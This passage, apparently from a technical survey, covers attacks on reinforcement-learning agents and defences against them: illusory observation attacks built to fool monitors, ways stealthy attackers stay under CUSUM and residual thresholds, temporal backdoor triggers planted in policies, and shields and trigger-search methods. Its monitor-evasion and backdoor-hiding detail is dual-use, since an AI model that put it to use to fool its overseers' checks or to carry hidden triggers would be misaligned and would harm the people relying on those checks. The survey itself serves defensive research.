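Franzmeyer and colleagues asked whether an attacker could avoid detection altogether. In what they call a perfect illusory attack, every history of observations and actions is exactly as probable as it would be without the attack, but the true states and rewards differ. A monitor that relies on observations and actions therefore can't do better than guessing, no matter how long its memory is or how many runs it examines. Checking the agent's actions doesn't help because the agent responds normally to observations that look normal.

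Such an attack is possible only in some environments. If a task always starts in the same state and every action has one certain result, only the true sequence of observations fits the agent's actions. The attacker needs some randomness, for instance in the starting state, to show a different sequence that is just as plausible. The false sequence must also lead the agent to actions that change what really happens, so the attack cannot work on an agent that ignores its observations.

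To carry out the attack, the attacker must:

- replace any observation with any other, without a limit on the size of the change;
- know the probabilities of the starting states and transitions;
- know which actions the agent takes;
- keep true rewards and other reliable signals from reaching the agent.

The attacker doesn't need to know the agent's policy, and in Franzmeyer and colleagues' version it needs the true state only at the first step. In CartPole, the attacker first shows the agent a mirror image of the true state, so a pole leaning slightly left appears to lean slightly right. The false state is plausible because the pole is equally likely to lean either way. From then on, the attacker feeds the agent's actions into a simulation that began from the false state and shows the agent the results. The agent balances the simulated pole while the real one falls over.

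### Training an approximate version

For cases where no perfect attack exists, Franzmeyer and colleagues train an approximate one by reinforcement learning. (Versions of the paper call it an R-illusory or ε-illusory attack.) At each step, the attacker earns

−(agent's reward) − λ × (distance between the false observation and the one the model predicts)

The prediction is based on the previous false observation and the agent's action. The weight λ sets how strongly the attacker prioritises avoiding detection. Results barely changed for values of λ between 1 and 1,000. The attacks were no longer illusory at values below that range, and the attacker did not alter the observations at values above it.

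The table shows the agent's average reward and, in brackets, the share of runs that the monitor flagged. The SA-MDP and approximate attacks had the same limit on the size of their changes, and the perfect attack had no limit.

| Task | No attack | SA-MDP attack | Approximate illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
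| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

Avoiding detection made the attack less effective, but the agent still lost most of its reward in most cases. The perfect attack was weakest on Hopper, perhaps because the robot moves its foot in much the same way whatever it observes. Existing defences helped little. The approximate attack scored 67% without a defence, 59% with randomised smoothing and 65% with ATLA, where a higher percentage means more damage. Training the agent against illusory attacks also helped little, with a score of 64%.

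A monitor with a high detection rate may still raise the alarm too late. In CartPole, a reward of 9 under the SA-MDP attack means the pole fell after about nine steps. The monitor flagged all of these runs, but the table doesn't show at which step.

In HalfCheetah, the monitor flagged 0% of attacked runs but about 3% of clean runs, so the false observations fitted the model better than real ones did. In principle, a defender could treat too few alarms as a warning, but would need about 100 runs without an alarm before chance became an unlikely explanation (0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 5%).

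Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed short videos of Pendulum and CartPole to ten university students, who did not know that the study was about attacks. The students judged 34% of clean videos to be suspicious, compared with 81% under the SA-MDP attack and 32% under the approximate illusory attack. They could clearly recognise the cruder SA-MDP attack, but the study is too small to show that people cannot detect illusory attacks. The CartPole clips also lasted only ten frames, and the students were far from reliable judges of normal behaviour, since they flagged a third of the clean videos.

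### What a longer history could reveal

These detection rates come from a monitor that checks single steps. Franzmeyer and colleagues based it on a method that accumulates evidence, but their tasks are deterministic, so the monitor classifies each transition as possible or impossible and raises an alarm at the first impossible one. The approximate attacker is also trained only to make single steps look right, so a monitor that uses a longer history might catch it.

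In theory, a defender can check three things: whether each observation is a possible state, whether the next observation has the right probabilities given the current observation and action, and whether earlier observations improve the prediction. Suppose gusts move a drone one metre east, one metre west or not at all, each with probability 1/3. If an attacker shows the drone moving east at every step, each movement looks normal, but ten in a row has a probability of 1 in 59,049. The attacker could instead repeat the cycle east, still, west. All three movements then occur equally often, and only the third check would find that each one predicts the next.

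The third check assumes that the environment has the Markov property when nobody is attacking it. If real gusts last for several steps, earlier movements help predict later ones even without an attack, and the check would raise false alarms. The defender would have to learn the normal pattern, which makes the monitor harder to build. The attack also becomes harder, because the false observations must reproduce that pattern. Testing for dependence over long periods takes a lot of data, so Franzmeyer and colleagues also define attacks whose observations look normal only over the last n steps. Such an attack may escape detection if the defender has only a few runs to examine.

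### Channels the attacker cannot reach

No monitor can detect a perfect illusory attack from the observations alone, so Franzmeyer and colleagues propose giving the agent some observations that an attacker cannot alter, which they call reality feedback. They tested this in CartPole by protecting either the two pole measurements or the two cart measurements. The table shows the agent's reward, which is normally 500.

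| Protected measurements | Ordinary agent | Agent trained under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pole angle and angular velocity | 9.8 | 182 |
| Cart position and velocity | 8.8 | 15.5 |

The protected measurements helped only an agent that had learned to rely on them. The choice of measurements also mattered, because an agent that knows only the cart's position can do little to balance the pole. Even the best combination recovered less than 40% of the normal reward. These results come from a single simple task, and in a larger system it may be hard to know in advance which measurements to protect.

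A protected channel could also help a monitor. If the monitor has the true pole angle, the attacker must choose a false cart position that fits it, which leaves fewer options. If the protected measurement is unrelated to the others, the attacker can ignore it.

### Why hidden variables cause false alarms

A hidden variable also makes attacks harder to detect, because the next observation becomes less predictable. Suppose a monitor predicts a drone's next position with a standard error of 1 metre. If it flags errors above 3.3 metres, it raises a false alarm on about 0.1% of steps, or about once every 100 seconds at ten steps per second.

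Now suppose the drone flies in wind it cannot measure, which adds independent variation of 2 metres. The total standard error is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 metres. With the old threshold, the monitor would raise a false alarm on 14% of steps, more than once a second. Raising the threshold to 7.4 metres restores the old false-alarm rate, but an attacker who knows the threshold can falsify each reading by more than twice as much as before.

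If the wind is steady, a monitor with memory can estimate it from earlier readings and make narrower predictions. But an attacker can exploit this by falsifying the readings to show a slow drift to the east. The monitor may then infer a west wind and adjust its predictions to match the false readings. Giving a monitor more freedom to explain unexpected readings by hidden variables therefore makes it more likely to miss attacks that imitate the effects of those variables.

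The best evidence that modelling hidden variables is still worthwhile comes from industrial control. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo et al., 2016) compared two types of model in a simulated power grid. One predicted the grid's frequency from its recent values alone. The other estimated a hidden state from the readings and the control commands. At the same rate of false alarms, the largest undetected change in frequency was about ten times smaller with the hidden-state model. Some of that improvement may come from using the commands, which the simpler model ignored.

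### Accumulating small errors

Urbina and colleagues distinguish stateless tests, which judge each residual separately, from stateful tests, which also keep a record of earlier residuals. Their main stateful test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + rₖ − δ)

Here rₖ is the size of the latest residual and δ is slightly larger than the average residual in normal operation. The sum S stays close to zero when nothing is wrong, but a run of moderately large residuals pushes it up. The monitor raises an alarm when S passes a threshold τ, then resets S to zero.

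An attacker who knows both tests can still evade them, but the stateful test keeps the accumulated error smaller. Suppose the normal residual averages 0.3 and rarely exceeds 1, so the designer sets the stateless threshold at 1. If each prediction starts from the last reported reading, the attacker can add an error of 1 at every step, for a total of 100 after 100 steps. Against a CUSUM with δ = 0.4 and τ = 2, the attacker can add 2.4 at the first step, which raises S to the threshold, but only 0.4 at each later step, for a total of 42 after 100 steps.

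Urbina and colleagues tested this in a room-sized water treatment plant. One stage controls the water's pH with a pump that adds acid. In their model, the pH starts falling 35 time steps after the pump turns on and starts rising 20 steps after it turns off. Because of these delays, the model has to include earlier commands. In one attack, the pump stayed on when commanded to turn off but reported that it was off. The stateful test detected the attack and the stateless test missed it, although both had a 1% chance of a false alarm.

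For a stricter comparison, Urbina and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model, the test and the threshold, and always stays just below it. The detection rate is then zero by definition, so they measure how much damage an undetected attacker can do in a given time and compare it with the average time between false alarms.

By that measure, the stateful test did better than the stateless one in the treatment plant, on data from a large working water facility, and in the power-grid simulation. In one experiment, the attacker reported that a tank's water level was rising more slowly than it really was, and an error of 0.3 metres was enough to make the tank overflow. The stateful test could prevent a spill with one false alarm every 170 minutes, while the stateless test needed a threshold so low that false alarms became very frequent. The stateless test did better only in the power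 grid when false alarms came every two or three seconds, a rate no operator would tolerate.

A better model also slowed the attacker down. An undetected attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH below 5, where the water damages the equipment, against the most detailed model of the acidity stage, but less than three minutes against two simpler models. Given enough time, the attacker succeeded against all of them, so the monitor's value depends on whether something else, such as a manual check, would reveal the problem before the pH falls that far.

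In the data from the water facility, a model of two closely related signals also left less room for an undetected attack than a model of one signal, provided the attacker controlled only one of them. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can put the plant in any state while keeping the residuals at their normal level. A perfect illusory attack can achieve much the same without controlling the actuators, because the agent's own actions cause the damage.

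### Detectors for reinforcement-learning agents

Detectors for reinforcement learning increasingly use sequences too. Wu and colleagues' survey describes AD3, which looks for unusual patterns in the agent's actions, and other detectors that use recurrent networks or check whether video frames follow smoothly from one another. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced DEXTER, which calculates anomaly scores from features of the observation sequence. One version feeds all the scores so far into a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test. The paper tests detectors on noise that is correlated over time, which is harder to spot from single observations.

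*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine types of fault in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a step with a fault as more suspicious than a clean step from the same part of the run, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector | Average score |
|---|---|
| Several one-step models, smallest prediction error | 0.874 |
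| Features of a window of recent steps | 0.839 |
| Disagreement between one-step models | 0.720 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 |

A one-step detector ranked first in the LunarLander comparison and CUSUM performed no better than chance. This seems to contradict the industrial results, but CUSUM's performance depends on the errors it adds up. Urbina and colleagues used the errors of a model of the plant, while other statistics can build up during a normal run as the lander descends and settles. LunarLander also gives the agent nearly everything it needs to predict the next step, so a longer history helps less than it would in a system with important hidden variables. The comparison covers one policy in one environment, with 20 faulty runs for each fault, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

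The best detectors scored above 0.99 on random noise, missing readings and readings shuffled in time, but the best score on delayed observations was only 0.697. Every delayed reading is genuine, and two successive readings form a real transition. The only inconsistency is that the monitor pairs them with a later action than the one that caused the change. If the agent repeats the same action for a while, that inconsistency disappears too. An attacker who delays observations may therefore be hard to detect without secure time stamps.

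Mittag and colleagues test detection on injected faults that do not change in response to the detector. High scores on these faults do not show how well a detector would perform against an attacker who knows about it and adapts, as Urbina and colleagues' attacker does.

*AD²* (2026) presents a detector for self-driving cars that uses a transformer to check whether the overlapping views of three cameras agree, and whether they change plausibly between two successive time steps. An attacker who controls only one camera would have to make its false view agree with the other two. But an attacker who controls all three could try to produce false views that agree with each other and change smoothly, and a slow drift is hard to detect from two time steps. The detector also learns from labelled examples, so its results on familiar attacks are weak evidence of how well it would detect new ones.

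### What to do after an alarm

Detection is useful only if the system can respond safely. Urbina and colleagues call safe response one of the biggest challenges for future work. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers made a controller stop using its sensors after an alarm and estimate the system's state from its own commands. They checked that a false alarm would not make the system unsafe.

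That precaution is especially important when the environment has hidden variables. A controller that ignores its sensors is in the same position as a robot with delayed observations, except that the delay keeps growing. Its estimate gets worse with every step, and faster if wind or wear affects the system. An attacker could also set off the alarm to force the controller into this mode. The fallback therefore has to be safe with very little information. A warehouse robot could simply stop, but a drone in the air still has to land.

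## How can a backdoor hide in a sequence of observations?

Training a good policy is expensive, so many users download one or pay somebody else to train it. A malicious supplier can build in a backdoor and does not need to tamper with anything while the policy runs. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that drives normally until somebody puts a special sticker in view of its camera, so the owner could test it for weeks without seeing anything wrong.

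### A trigger in a single image

The simplest trigger is a small patch in one image. Bharti and colleagues trained a policy for the Atari game Breakout to stop moving whenever a 6 × 6 pixel square appeared at the top left of the screen. The policy otherwise played very well, but it quickly lost its lives when the square appeared. Even a memoryless policy can recognise such a trigger, because a single input contains all of it.

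The triggered action may look good at first. In a small example from the same paper, the trigger makes the agent go right, which earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. Going left earns nothing at first but is worth γ/(1 − γ) in the long run, or 99 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. A check on immediate rewards would miss the harmful action.

### Triggers spread over time

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, spread the trigger over several observations. The policy they attack uses an LSTM for memory. It assigns 1,000 computing jobs to ten machines in a cloud service and receives more reward when jobs finish sooner. After corrupting the training, the attacker can pose as an ordinary customer and send jobs that follow the secret trigger pattern.

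One pattern covers four values in a row. The second must be 2.6 to 3 below the first, the third 90 to 100 above the second, and the fourth both 12 to 25 below the third and 70 to 79 above the first. If the values are job sizes, as the set-up suggests, 160, 157.2, 252 and 233 would fit. None of these sizes is remarkable on its own, since job sizes in the experiment average 200 with a standard deviation of 20, and about one job in 200 is as large as 252. But if sizes are independent, fewer than one in 50 million sets of four successive jobs would fit the pattern by chance, so ordinary testing would almost never reveal it.

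Yu and colleagues tried four patterns, each four to six observations long. On average, performance fell after 97.5% of triggers. Without a trigger, the policy performed 97.8% as well as a normally trained one.

An opponent's actions can also serve as a trigger. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, tested this in four games between two simulated robots. The attacker controls one robot and makes it stand still for a while to activate the backdoor in the other. The table shows how often the backdoored robot won.

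| Game | Clean policy | Backdoor, no trigger | Backdoor, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% |

The backdoor barely affected normal play except in Sumo, where it lowered the win rate by about seven percentage points. The trigger reduced the win rate by 17 to 37 points, but defeats did not always increase. In the humanoid race, they fell from 52.2% to 20.8% because ties rose from 0.7% to 69.3%. The clean policy in the table faced a normal opponent, so the comparison does not show how much of the decline comes from meeting an unfamiliar, motionless robot.

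A longer trigger generally did more damage. In the ant race, the win rate was 40.9% after a trigger of five steps and 5.0% after one of 100 steps, but a robot that stands still for 100 steps is easier to notice. To balance damage against detectability, *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) trains a separate network to choose when an opponent should perform the trigger, with a penalty for each trigger step.

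The jobs and the motionless robot are real, so a transition monitor that looks for false observations has nothing to find.

### How a policy remembers the trigger

Suppose a backdoor activates when an opponent steps left, left and then right. To recognise this sequence, the policy has to track how many of its steps the opponent has completed in order, a number k from 0 to 3. A step to the right has no effect when k is 0, but activates the backdoor when k is 2. Once k reaches 3, the policy can keep it there and continue to lose on purpose after the opponent returns to normal play.

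A recurrent network can learn to recognise a trigger sequence using its ordinary memory. Wang and colleagues point out that a user could easily spot an explicit "triggered" variable in a program, so they trained an LSTM to imitate a program that had one. The LSTM's weights encode the same behaviour but are much harder to read. A policy with a frame stack can recognise a sequence only if the whole sequence fits in the stack or the earlier steps leave a visible trace in the later frames.

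The network's memory limits how long the triggered behaviour lasts. Yu and colleagues designed it to last three to seven steps in their main tests, because an LSTM needs more neurons and training to remember for longer. Performance recovered soon afterwards. Wang and colleagues trained their policy to lose quickly, before its memory of the trigger could fade. It lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than a robot that did nothing.

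The damage can outlast the memory too. A robot that has fallen over stays down, and badly assigned jobs hold up the jobs behind them. When two triggers arrived close together in the cloud experiment, the second tended to cause longer delays because the system had not recovered from the first.

Resetting the policy's memory cancels an active trigger but does not remove the backdoor, because the backdoor is part of the trained network. This differs from false observations, which corrupt what the policy remembers during a run.

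More training on clean data may not remove the backdoor either. Wang and colleagues retrained their policies on 1,000 normal games. The win rate under the trigger rose by 7 to 15 points in three of the four games and fell from 9.9% to 5.0% in the humanoid race. Another 500 rounds of training changed the results by about one point at most. Wang and colleagues suggest that the trigger is too rare in normal games for the network to unlearn its response.

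### Removing what clean observations never contain

Bharti and colleagues developed a defence that leaves the policy unchanged and cleans its inputs. Each observation is a list of D numbers, and the defender needs a trusted environment in which nobody activates the trigger:

1. Run the policy in the trusted environment and record n observations.
2. Calculate their covariance matrix and its eigenvectors. These are perpendicular directions, and each has an eigenvalue λ that measures how much the clean observations vary in that direction.
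3. Keep the d directions with the largest eigenvalues. Together they form the safe subspace.
4. During use, project each observation onto the safe subspace, which removes everything in the other directions, and give the result to the policy.

Suppose each observation is a pair of numbers and the second is always 0 in clean runs. If the attacker changes (3, 0) to (3, 5), the projection turns it back into (3, 0). In general, if P is the projection and the trigger f lies entirely outside the safe subspace, then

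P(s + f) = P(s)

The equation holds for any f the attacker chooses, including one that uses the whole history to decide when and how to apply the trigger. It does not require the Markov property. It would also apply to a recurrent policy, because no part of the trigger would ever reach the policy's memory.

The full guarantee covers memoryless policies in an MDP. With enough clean observations, it limits the loss compared with the best policy to

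L/(1 − γ)² × √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

Here L limits how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with the observation. The sum of eigenvalues measures how much ordinary information the projection discards, and ε is the error from estimating the safe subspace from a limited sample. With γ at 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so the bound is useful only if clean observations hardly vary in the directions the defence removes. Extending this bound to recurrent policies would require a new proof.

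The method worked well against the square trigger in Breakout. It kept about 20,000 of the 28,224 directions in a stack of four frames, and with enough clean samples it restored the policy's normal score. It also worked in a boxing game where the trigger changed a byte that is always 0 in clean play.

But the guarantee covers only triggers outside the safe subspace, and an attacker can choose one inside it. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) used a missing tile in Breakout's wall as the trigger. The game's rules make that particular gap practically impossible, but tiles often disappear in normal play, so the projection keeps the gap, and the defence did not improve the score.

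A backdoor is easier to hide in a sequence because none of the observations has to look unusual. The projection removes directions in which clean data never vary, so it does not remove this trigger, which is a rare combination of ordinary values. A job size of 252 lies in the same direction as one of 200, so the projection leaves it unchanged. Projecting four successive jobs together would not help if their sizes are independent, because clean data would then vary equally in all four directions and the safe subspace would contain every possible sequence.

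*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies subspace projection to policies that control mobile networks and reports full recovery with as few as eight clean observations. It keeps the same restriction on the attacker, who may use the whole history to choose the trigger but can only change observations in directions outside the safe subspace.

### Reconstructing a trigger from single inputs

Defenders can also try to work out what the trigger looks like. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, searches for a pattern that produces the same output on every image it is added to. The defender can then train the network to ignore that pattern. This approach assumes that a single input can activate the backdoor.

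That assumption fails for a trigger of ten steps. If an opponent has four possible moves, a defender who tests each move separately, with the agent's memory blank each time, will see four normal responses. But there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of ten moves, and perhaps only one activates the backdoor. Yu and colleagues make a similar objection to Neural Cleanse and to STRIP, which checks individual inputs by disturbing them strongly, because both methods treat inputs as isolated.

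Reconstructing triggers can work poorly even with single images. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, tested Neural Cleanse on policies with patch triggers. In Breakout, it lowered the average score from 16.25 to 6.45 with triggers and from 22.93 to 8.22 without them. Bharti and colleagues' projection scored 21.46 both with and without triggers. Chen, Chin and colleagues also tried SHINE, a newer method that reconstructs patches and retrains the policy, but could not reproduce its published results even after writing to its first author.

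*PolicyCleanse* (2022) targets triggers made of an opponent's actions. It trains an opponent to find sequences of actions that lower the suspect policy's reward, then retrains the policy to resist them. The defender needs access to the policy's weights to retrain it.

### Searching over sequences

Plan2Cleanse also looks for harmful sequences, but it uses planning instead of training an opponent. It needs a simulator and the ability to run the suspect policy, but not the policy's weights or any clean data. The search uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each branch of the tree is a possible sequence of the opponent's actions:

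1. Start from a state in the simulator and follow the tree to a point where it can grow.
2. Add a new opponent action. With a set probability, choose it at random from all possible actions. Otherwise, choose it from the region around the most damaging action found so far.
3. Simulate the suspect policy's response and continue to a fixed depth.
4. Score the sequence by how much reward the policy lost, and pass the highest score back up the tree.
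5. Repeat until the search budget runs out, then replay the most damaging sequences to check that they reliably cause a failure.

The score for an opponent action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = −r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the suspect policy's reward and a′ ranges over the opponent actions that the search has tried in the next state s′. Sequences that hurt the policy get high scores, so the search spends more time on similar ones.

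Chen and colleagues repeated the search with 500 random seeds and up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table shows how often each method found at least one working trigger. In the mobile-network task, a malicious phone sends a sequence of signals to a policy that assigns phones to base stations. The three versions of that task differ in how readily the backdoor responds to its trigger.

| Task | Random search | *PolicyCleanse* | Plan2Cleanse |
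|---|---|---|---|
| Ant race | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid race | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network, responsive | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, moderate | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, rarely responsive | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse had its clearest advantage when the backdoor rarely responded. It found no triggers in clean policies, which suggests it was not just finding ordinary weaknesses. The ant race is a weak test because random search did almost as well there as *PolicyCleanse*.

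Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can still miss triggers. It works best when part of a trigger already lowers the reward, because it can then follow that drop towards the full sequence. If the reward doesn't change until the tenth correct move, the search is little better than random guessing. The sequences it found were close to the true triggers but not identical, so these policies also responded to approximate versions. A trigger with narrow limits, such as the one in the cloud experiment, could be much harder to find.

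Once the defender has a list of triggers, Plan2Cleanse can also protect the policy during use. When the opponent's action is close to a known trigger action, the defence simulates several variations of the policy's next action and picks the one with the highest reward over the next few steps. In the humanoid race, this raised the win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean policy won 47.0%, so some of the gain probably comes from the extra planning. In the ant race, Plan2Cleanse reached 31.3%, compared with 40.3% for *PolicyCleanse*.

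Finding a trigger took an average of 46 simulated steps in the humanoid race and 384 in the ant race, compared with 765 and 1,296 for *PolicyCleanse*. Protection during use takes more simulation in both races, about 2,000 steps for each replanned action. The network task needs about 50 steps per action, which took 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer. The defence replans only when it recognises a trigger, so it doesn't protect against triggers that the search missed.

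### The part of the state that the defender cannot see

Chen and colleagues note that a policy with an extended trigger "remains Markovian" if the state records whether the trigger is active. In the left-left-right example, the state must also include the progress k. As with delayed observations, adding the missing information to the state restores the Markov property.

The repair is correct, but the defender usually cannot see k. Two moments in a game can look identical even though k is 0 in one and 2 in the other. The same step to the right is harmless in the first but activates the backdoor in the second. The defender therefore faces a POMDP whose hidden state is inside the suspect policy. Testing the policy on every possible observation would not show that it is safe, because each response also depends on what came before.

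Chen and colleagues write that, by the Markov property, Plan2Cleanse can start its search from any state in the middle of a run. That is true only if the defender restores the policy's memory along with the robots' positions. Otherwise k goes back to 0, and the search can find only triggers that fit within its depth, which was ten steps in the humanoid race. A defender who runs the policy locally can copy its memory without understanding it, but a defender who can only send observations to a remote service may have to replay the whole history before each test.

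A defender with access to the network's internals could look for k directly, since a recurrent policy must store its progress in its activations. Vyas and colleagues tried a related approach in a grid world where a single observation of lava squares in the shape of a cross activates the backdoor. They trained simple classifiers on the network's activations in clean runs to flag unusual activations. The classifiers detected up to 92% of episodes with a trigger, with 3% false alarms. But that network had no recurrent memory. A recurrent policy's activations also change with its ordinary history, so a small change in k would be harder to distinguish from normal variation.

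## Do shields still work when part of the state is hidden?

A defender who cannot find a backdoor can still check what the policy is about to do. A shield blocks actions that could break a stated safety rule, whether they result from a backdoor, a false observation or poor training. It cannot prevent harm that the rule leaves out, such as a robot losing a game on purpose. It also needs information about the state of the environment to determine whether an action could break the rule.

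### How to build a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields to reinforcement learning. Their construction has five steps:

1. Write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time. Convert it into an automaton, a simple machine whose state records whether the rule still holds and what it currently requires.
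2. Build a simplified model of the environment that includes everything the environment could do. It needs no probabilities.
3. Combine the two into a game. At each step the environment picks any outcome the model allows, then the agent picks an action. The agent loses if it ever breaks the rule.
4. Find the winning region, the set of game states from which the agent can keep the rule forever, whatever the environment does.
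5. During use, allow only actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region.

One example is a 100-litre hot water tank. Up to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the inflow could add 6 litres in three seconds. At 94 litres the tank is still within its limits, but opening the valve could make an overflow unavoidable.

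When the state is fully visible, solving the safety game used to build a shield takes little computation. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) puts it at a constant amount of work per state, and a memoryless rule, which depends only on the current state, is enough to win.

Some shields allow a small risk of an accident. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) begins with a shield that allows an action if the agent could then keep the probability of an accident over the next few steps at or below λ. If the agent sees the true state, starts safely and always has an allowed action, its probability of an accident within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ at 1%, that is 63% over 100 steps, so the bound is useful only for short runs or very small values of λ. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026)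 automates this kind of shield for small grid worlds by generating the model, calculating the risks before training and blocking the dangerous actions.

Both kinds of shield need the true current state and a correct model with the Markov property. The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues covers only environments that behave as the model allows. If the water tank leaked and its level fell faster than the model allows, the game would count as won, and the shield would allow every action from then on.

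### A shield at the door

Suppose the robot with the cue and the door must never set off the alarm. A shield that uses only the current observation always blocks the button, because pressing it can set off the alarm. As with the robust planner that had no information about the cue, the robot stays safe but gets no reward.

If the shield's state includes the recorded cue, it permits pressing after red and blocks it after blue, and the robot can earn its usual average of 0.5. But if an attacker swaps the cue, the shield permits exactly the presses that set off the alarm and blocks the safe ones. Its guarantee is false under this attack, unlike that of the shield without the cue, which held but gave up too much reward.

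The shield without the cue can also fail when there is no attacker, if the designer learns the shield's model from runs in which the robot presses only after red. Those runs contain no alarms, so the shield would not stop a different policy from pressing after blue.

### Tracking every state the agent could be in

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) presents shields for POMDPs. The shield tracks the belief support, the set of states that are possible given the history. It drops states that could not have produced the latest observation, much as Sun and Zheng's defence does, but it also looks ahead.

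A set of states is winning if some policy is certain to avoid every bad state and reaches the goal with probability 1, whichever state in the set is the real one. The shield allows an action only if every set that could follow is also winning. The goal matters because a shield that only avoids bad states may lead the agent to a point where the shield has to block every action.

The shield depends only on the set of possible states, not on their probabilities, so the designer needs to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. When the goal is to avoid bad states, the model may include transitions that never happen, as long as it includes every transition that can. The requirement for observations is stricter, because the theorems allow errors in the transition probabilities and rewards but assume that the model correctly lists which observations each state can produce.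 If the model omits the possibility that a blue cue looks red, the shield's set will exclude the true state when that happens.

A designer can allow for an attacker by adding false observations to the model, so that it treats every observation in the perturbation set B(s) as possible in state s. The true state then always stays in the set of states the shield considers possible, even if the attacker has memory, so the agent still avoids every bad state. An attacker might still prevent the agent from reaching the goal, because that depends partly on chance. The added observations can also make the shield much more restrictive. At the door, a cue that might be false leaves both colours possible, so the shield goes back to blocking every press.

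Carr and colleagues tested their shield on six grid tasks with hidden information. They trained each agent for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. The table shows in how many episodes the agent broke the safety rule, averaged over the six tasks. For the last two rows, they removed the shield partway through training.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
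|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros confirm the theorem's prediction for a correct model, but they don't measure how often a designer would get the model right in practice. Giving an agent the belief support without the shield helped it learn but did not make it safe.

The shield often helped agents learn too. In a maze of traps, an agent that chose actions at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield and reached the goal after about 47 with it. But in a refuelling task with very short episodes, an unshielded agent could do better by risking an empty tank.

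Computing the shields took from 2 seconds for 37 states to 167 seconds for 5,976. The problem can become much harder because n states have 2ⁿ − 1 possible belief supports, or about 137 billion for 37 states. The solver avoids listing them all. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) presents a method that handles larger environments by building shields in parts.

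### When a misreading is possible but unlikely

A shield based on belief supports treats a state with a probability of 1 in 10,000 like one with a probability of 49%. That is a problem for cameras and neural networks, which can occasionally mistake almost any state for another. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use the probabilities but allow for errors in estimating them:

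1. Use labelled data to estimate how often each state produces each reading, with a confidence interval for every rate.
2. During use, keep a set of beliefs that contains every belief consistent with the history and with those intervals.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability, over all these beliefs, that the action is safe.
4. Allow the action if this probability is at least a threshold β.

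In their worked example, there are two states that never change, and the belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The next reading has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new belief in state 1 is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

The highest is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it at a threshold of 0.5 but blocks it at 0.6.

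If the true rates lie within the intervals, the agent stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ, where γ is the lowest probability that an action judged safe keeps the agent in the safe region. Even with γ = 1 and β = 0.95, the guaranteed probability over 20 steps is only 36%. Raising it to 95% would require β to be about 0.997.

The proof lets the error rates vary within their intervals from step to step, so it covers fog that comes and goes if the intervals are wide enough. But data on ordinary errors cannot bound the rates under attack. An attacker who swaps readings at will can push them far outside the intervals, where the guarantee no longer applies.

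Scarbro and Mangal compared shields on four tasks. In TaxiNet, a camera guides an aircraft along a taxiway. In Obstacle, a robot crosses a grid where 50 states produce only three different observations. A run counts as failed if the agent enters an unsafe state, and as stuck if the shield blocks every action. The table shows each shield's results at the threshold with the fewest failures.

| Shield | TaxiNet: failed / stuck / finished | Obstacle: failed / stuck / finished |
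|---|---|---|
| Current reading only | 8.5% / 91.5% / 0% | 1–2% / 98–99% / about 0% |
| Single belief | 35.5% / 15.5% / 49% | 16% / 52% / 32% |
| Sampled set of beliefs | 26.5% / 26.5% / 47% | 8% / 86% / 6% |
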